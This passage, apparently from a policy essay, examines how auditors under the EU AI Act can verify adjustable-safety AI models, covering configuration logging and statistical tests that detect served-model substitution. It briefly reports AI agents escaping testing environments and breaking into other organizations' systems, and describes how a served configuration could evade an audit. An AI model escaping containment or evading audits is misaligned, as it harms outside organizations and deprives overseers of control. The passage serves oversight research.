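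The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for companies whose models pose systemic risks (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It later questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that escaped from testing environments and broke into other organizations' systems. By early December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, and Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

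The AI Act exempts research, so lawyers dispute whether it covers these incidents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) describes the argument that the exemption puts testing outside the Act. The dispute matters for runtime settings because a developer's least restricted version may exist only for internal tests, like the unfiltered mode in Si and colleagues' model. If the exemption is broad, the AI Office may have little power over such a version until it reaches customers. The Code expects signatories to manage risks during development too.

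The information requests cover security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The last two topics overlap with what an auditor of an adjustable model needs to know. But the AI Office has few people to check the answers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In a November letter, several civil society groups called on the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims, because the most demanding duties depend on what companies report about themselves (summarized in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

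### Five things an auditor must be able to do

An auditor of an adjustable model needs more than a copy of the developer's results. The Code helps with each of the auditor's tasks but doesn't fully cover any of them:

| Task | Help from the Code | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| List the permitted settings | Developers describe their versions, safeguards and system prompt | A complete list of values and combinations |
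| Select each setting | Evaluators get the version with the fewest safeguards | Access to every other setting |
| Know which setting was active in each test | Developers report how they ran each evaluation | A record for each request |
| Confirm that customers get the tested configuration | Evaluations must be good evidence of behavior in real use | A direct comparison with the public service |
| See how often people use each setting | Developers describe how people use the model | The share of use at each setting |

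The duty to provide "the system prompt" is ambiguous, because one model may run with several. Chan argues that a developer must supply the prompts for all its own products, such as the separate prompts for Grok 4's chat service and its API. The duty probably doesn't extend to prompts written by other companies, since the developer can't foresee them. If so, the developer's disclosure would omit most of the written policies that customers might use with a model like the one in Controllable Safety Alignment.

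An auditor should also try settings that aren't on the list, because the software may accept values the developer didn't intend to allow. If the permitted weights run from 0.2 to 0.6, for example, the server should reject 0.7 and 1.2.

For each test request, the developer's server should record the model version, the runtime setting, the system prompt, the filter thresholds, the reasoning mode and the model that answered. Such a log would have exposed the mislabelled reasoning mode in Gray Swan's tests. The Code restricts developers from storing or analyzing outside evaluators' requests and responses without permission, but a developer can comply by logging the configuration without the text. For a long system prompt, it can store a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the prompt that changes whenever the prompt does.

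The log should also record ordinary use, at least as daily totals for each setting. Without them, an auditor can't calculate the service's overall harm rate or notice that a small tier has grown. Totals reveal little about individual customers, so privacy is a weak reason to withhold them.

### Testing whether two interfaces serve the same model

The developer's records may be wrong, so the auditor needs an independent check that customers get what the auditor tested. Researchers have studied a similar problem, in which a company sells access to one model and secretly serves a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) treats this as a statistical test. The starting assumption is that, for every prompt x and response y,

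P_served(y | x) = P_claimed(y | x).

In other words, the served model gives every response with the same probability as the claimed one. The auditor looks for evidence against this.

In one method, from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), the auditor sends the same prompt to the service and to a trusted copy of the model. The auditor collects, say, one response from the service and 99 from the copy, then ranks all 100 by how unexpected each is given the copy's predictions. If the service runs the same model, its response is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so over many prompts its places should spread evenly. A different model's responses may cluster at one end. With the same number of requests, this test detected substitution more reliably than two older methods, including when the company used a different model for only some of the responses.

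Partial substitution can be hard to detect. In this invented example, the auditor sends 200 prompts and counts how often the service's response is among the five most surprising:

| What the service does | Expected count |
|---|---|
| Serves the claimed model | 10 |
| Replaces 10% of responses with a very different model's, which always rank in the top five | 29 |
| Replaces 10% with a similar model's, which rank there 15% of the time | 12 |
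| Serves the claimed model at a higher temperature, which doubles the share in the top five | 20 |

Chance alone moves the count by about 3 either way, so the auditor would catch the very different model but not the similar one. The honest service with a higher temperature would look more suspicious than the dishonest service with a similar model.

*API-TAIL* (2026) presents a test for distinguishing a substitute model from a legitimate change, such as a different temperature or default system prompt. The test looks for individual responses that remain unusual for the claimed model whatever temperature the auditor assumes. A substitute model produces such responses, while a legitimate change tends to shift the whole batch together. On each of 26 honest services running Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. When a substitute wrote 10% of the responses, the test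 caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases. An auditor who checked 20 honest services could expect up to one or two false alarms, so a single positive result should lead to further checks before any accusation.

API-TAIL tolerates different temperatures and system prompts, which makes sense for a customer who wants to know which model they are paying for but is a serious limitation for a safety auditor. Because those are runtime settings, a service could pass API-TAIL while running at a much less safe setting than the one the auditor tested, for example without a protective system prompt.

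A safety auditor should hold the model, prompt, temperature and filters constant, send the same requests through the test interface and an ordinary customer account, and require the developer to explain any systematic difference. Some of the requests must be risky. Two hundred cooking questions would probably show no difference between Fable and Mythos, because they would rarely trigger the extra classifiers.

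Even then, a test of writing style is a poor substitute for measuring harm. Suppose the harm rate is 0.1% at the tested setting and 0.3% at the served one. An auditor who compared only the rates of harmful responses would need about 7,800 requests to each interface to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

The auditor also needs a trusted copy of the model to compare with the service. Anyone can run their own copy of an open model such as Gemma, but only the developer can supply a copy of a closed model such as Claude. If the developer controls both the copy and the service, their results could match even if neither uses the configuration in the records. The developer could also recognize the auditor's requests and treat them differently, as Volkswagen's software did with emissions tests.

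Stronger evidence could come from chips that can sign a statement identifying the software they have loaded. The Code already mentions such hardware as a way to protect a model's weights from theft. A developer could also use it to prove which weights and system prompt handled a request. The proof would have to cover the filters too, since they often run on separate machines.

### What a fixed constraint leaves to check

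If a developer fixes the harm limit in training and offers no safety settings, an auditor has none to list or select. Each test record is also shorter, though it still needs the model version, the system prompt and options such as temperature.

The auditor still has to find out whether customers get the tested model. The developer may have retrained it since the audit, or compressed it to save money. The rank-based test can help, because its researchers used it to detect a compressed version of Google's Gemma 2. A difference is also easier to interpret when the developer claims to serve a single policy, because no permitted safety setting could account for it. But the test prompts need to include dangerous requests, since further training could weaken the harm limit without noticeably changing ordinary answers.

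When a model's weights are openly released, anyone can check that a downloaded file matches the tested one by comparing their digital fingerprints. Customers who use the model through another company's servers never see the file, so they have to rely on that company's word or on statistical tests.
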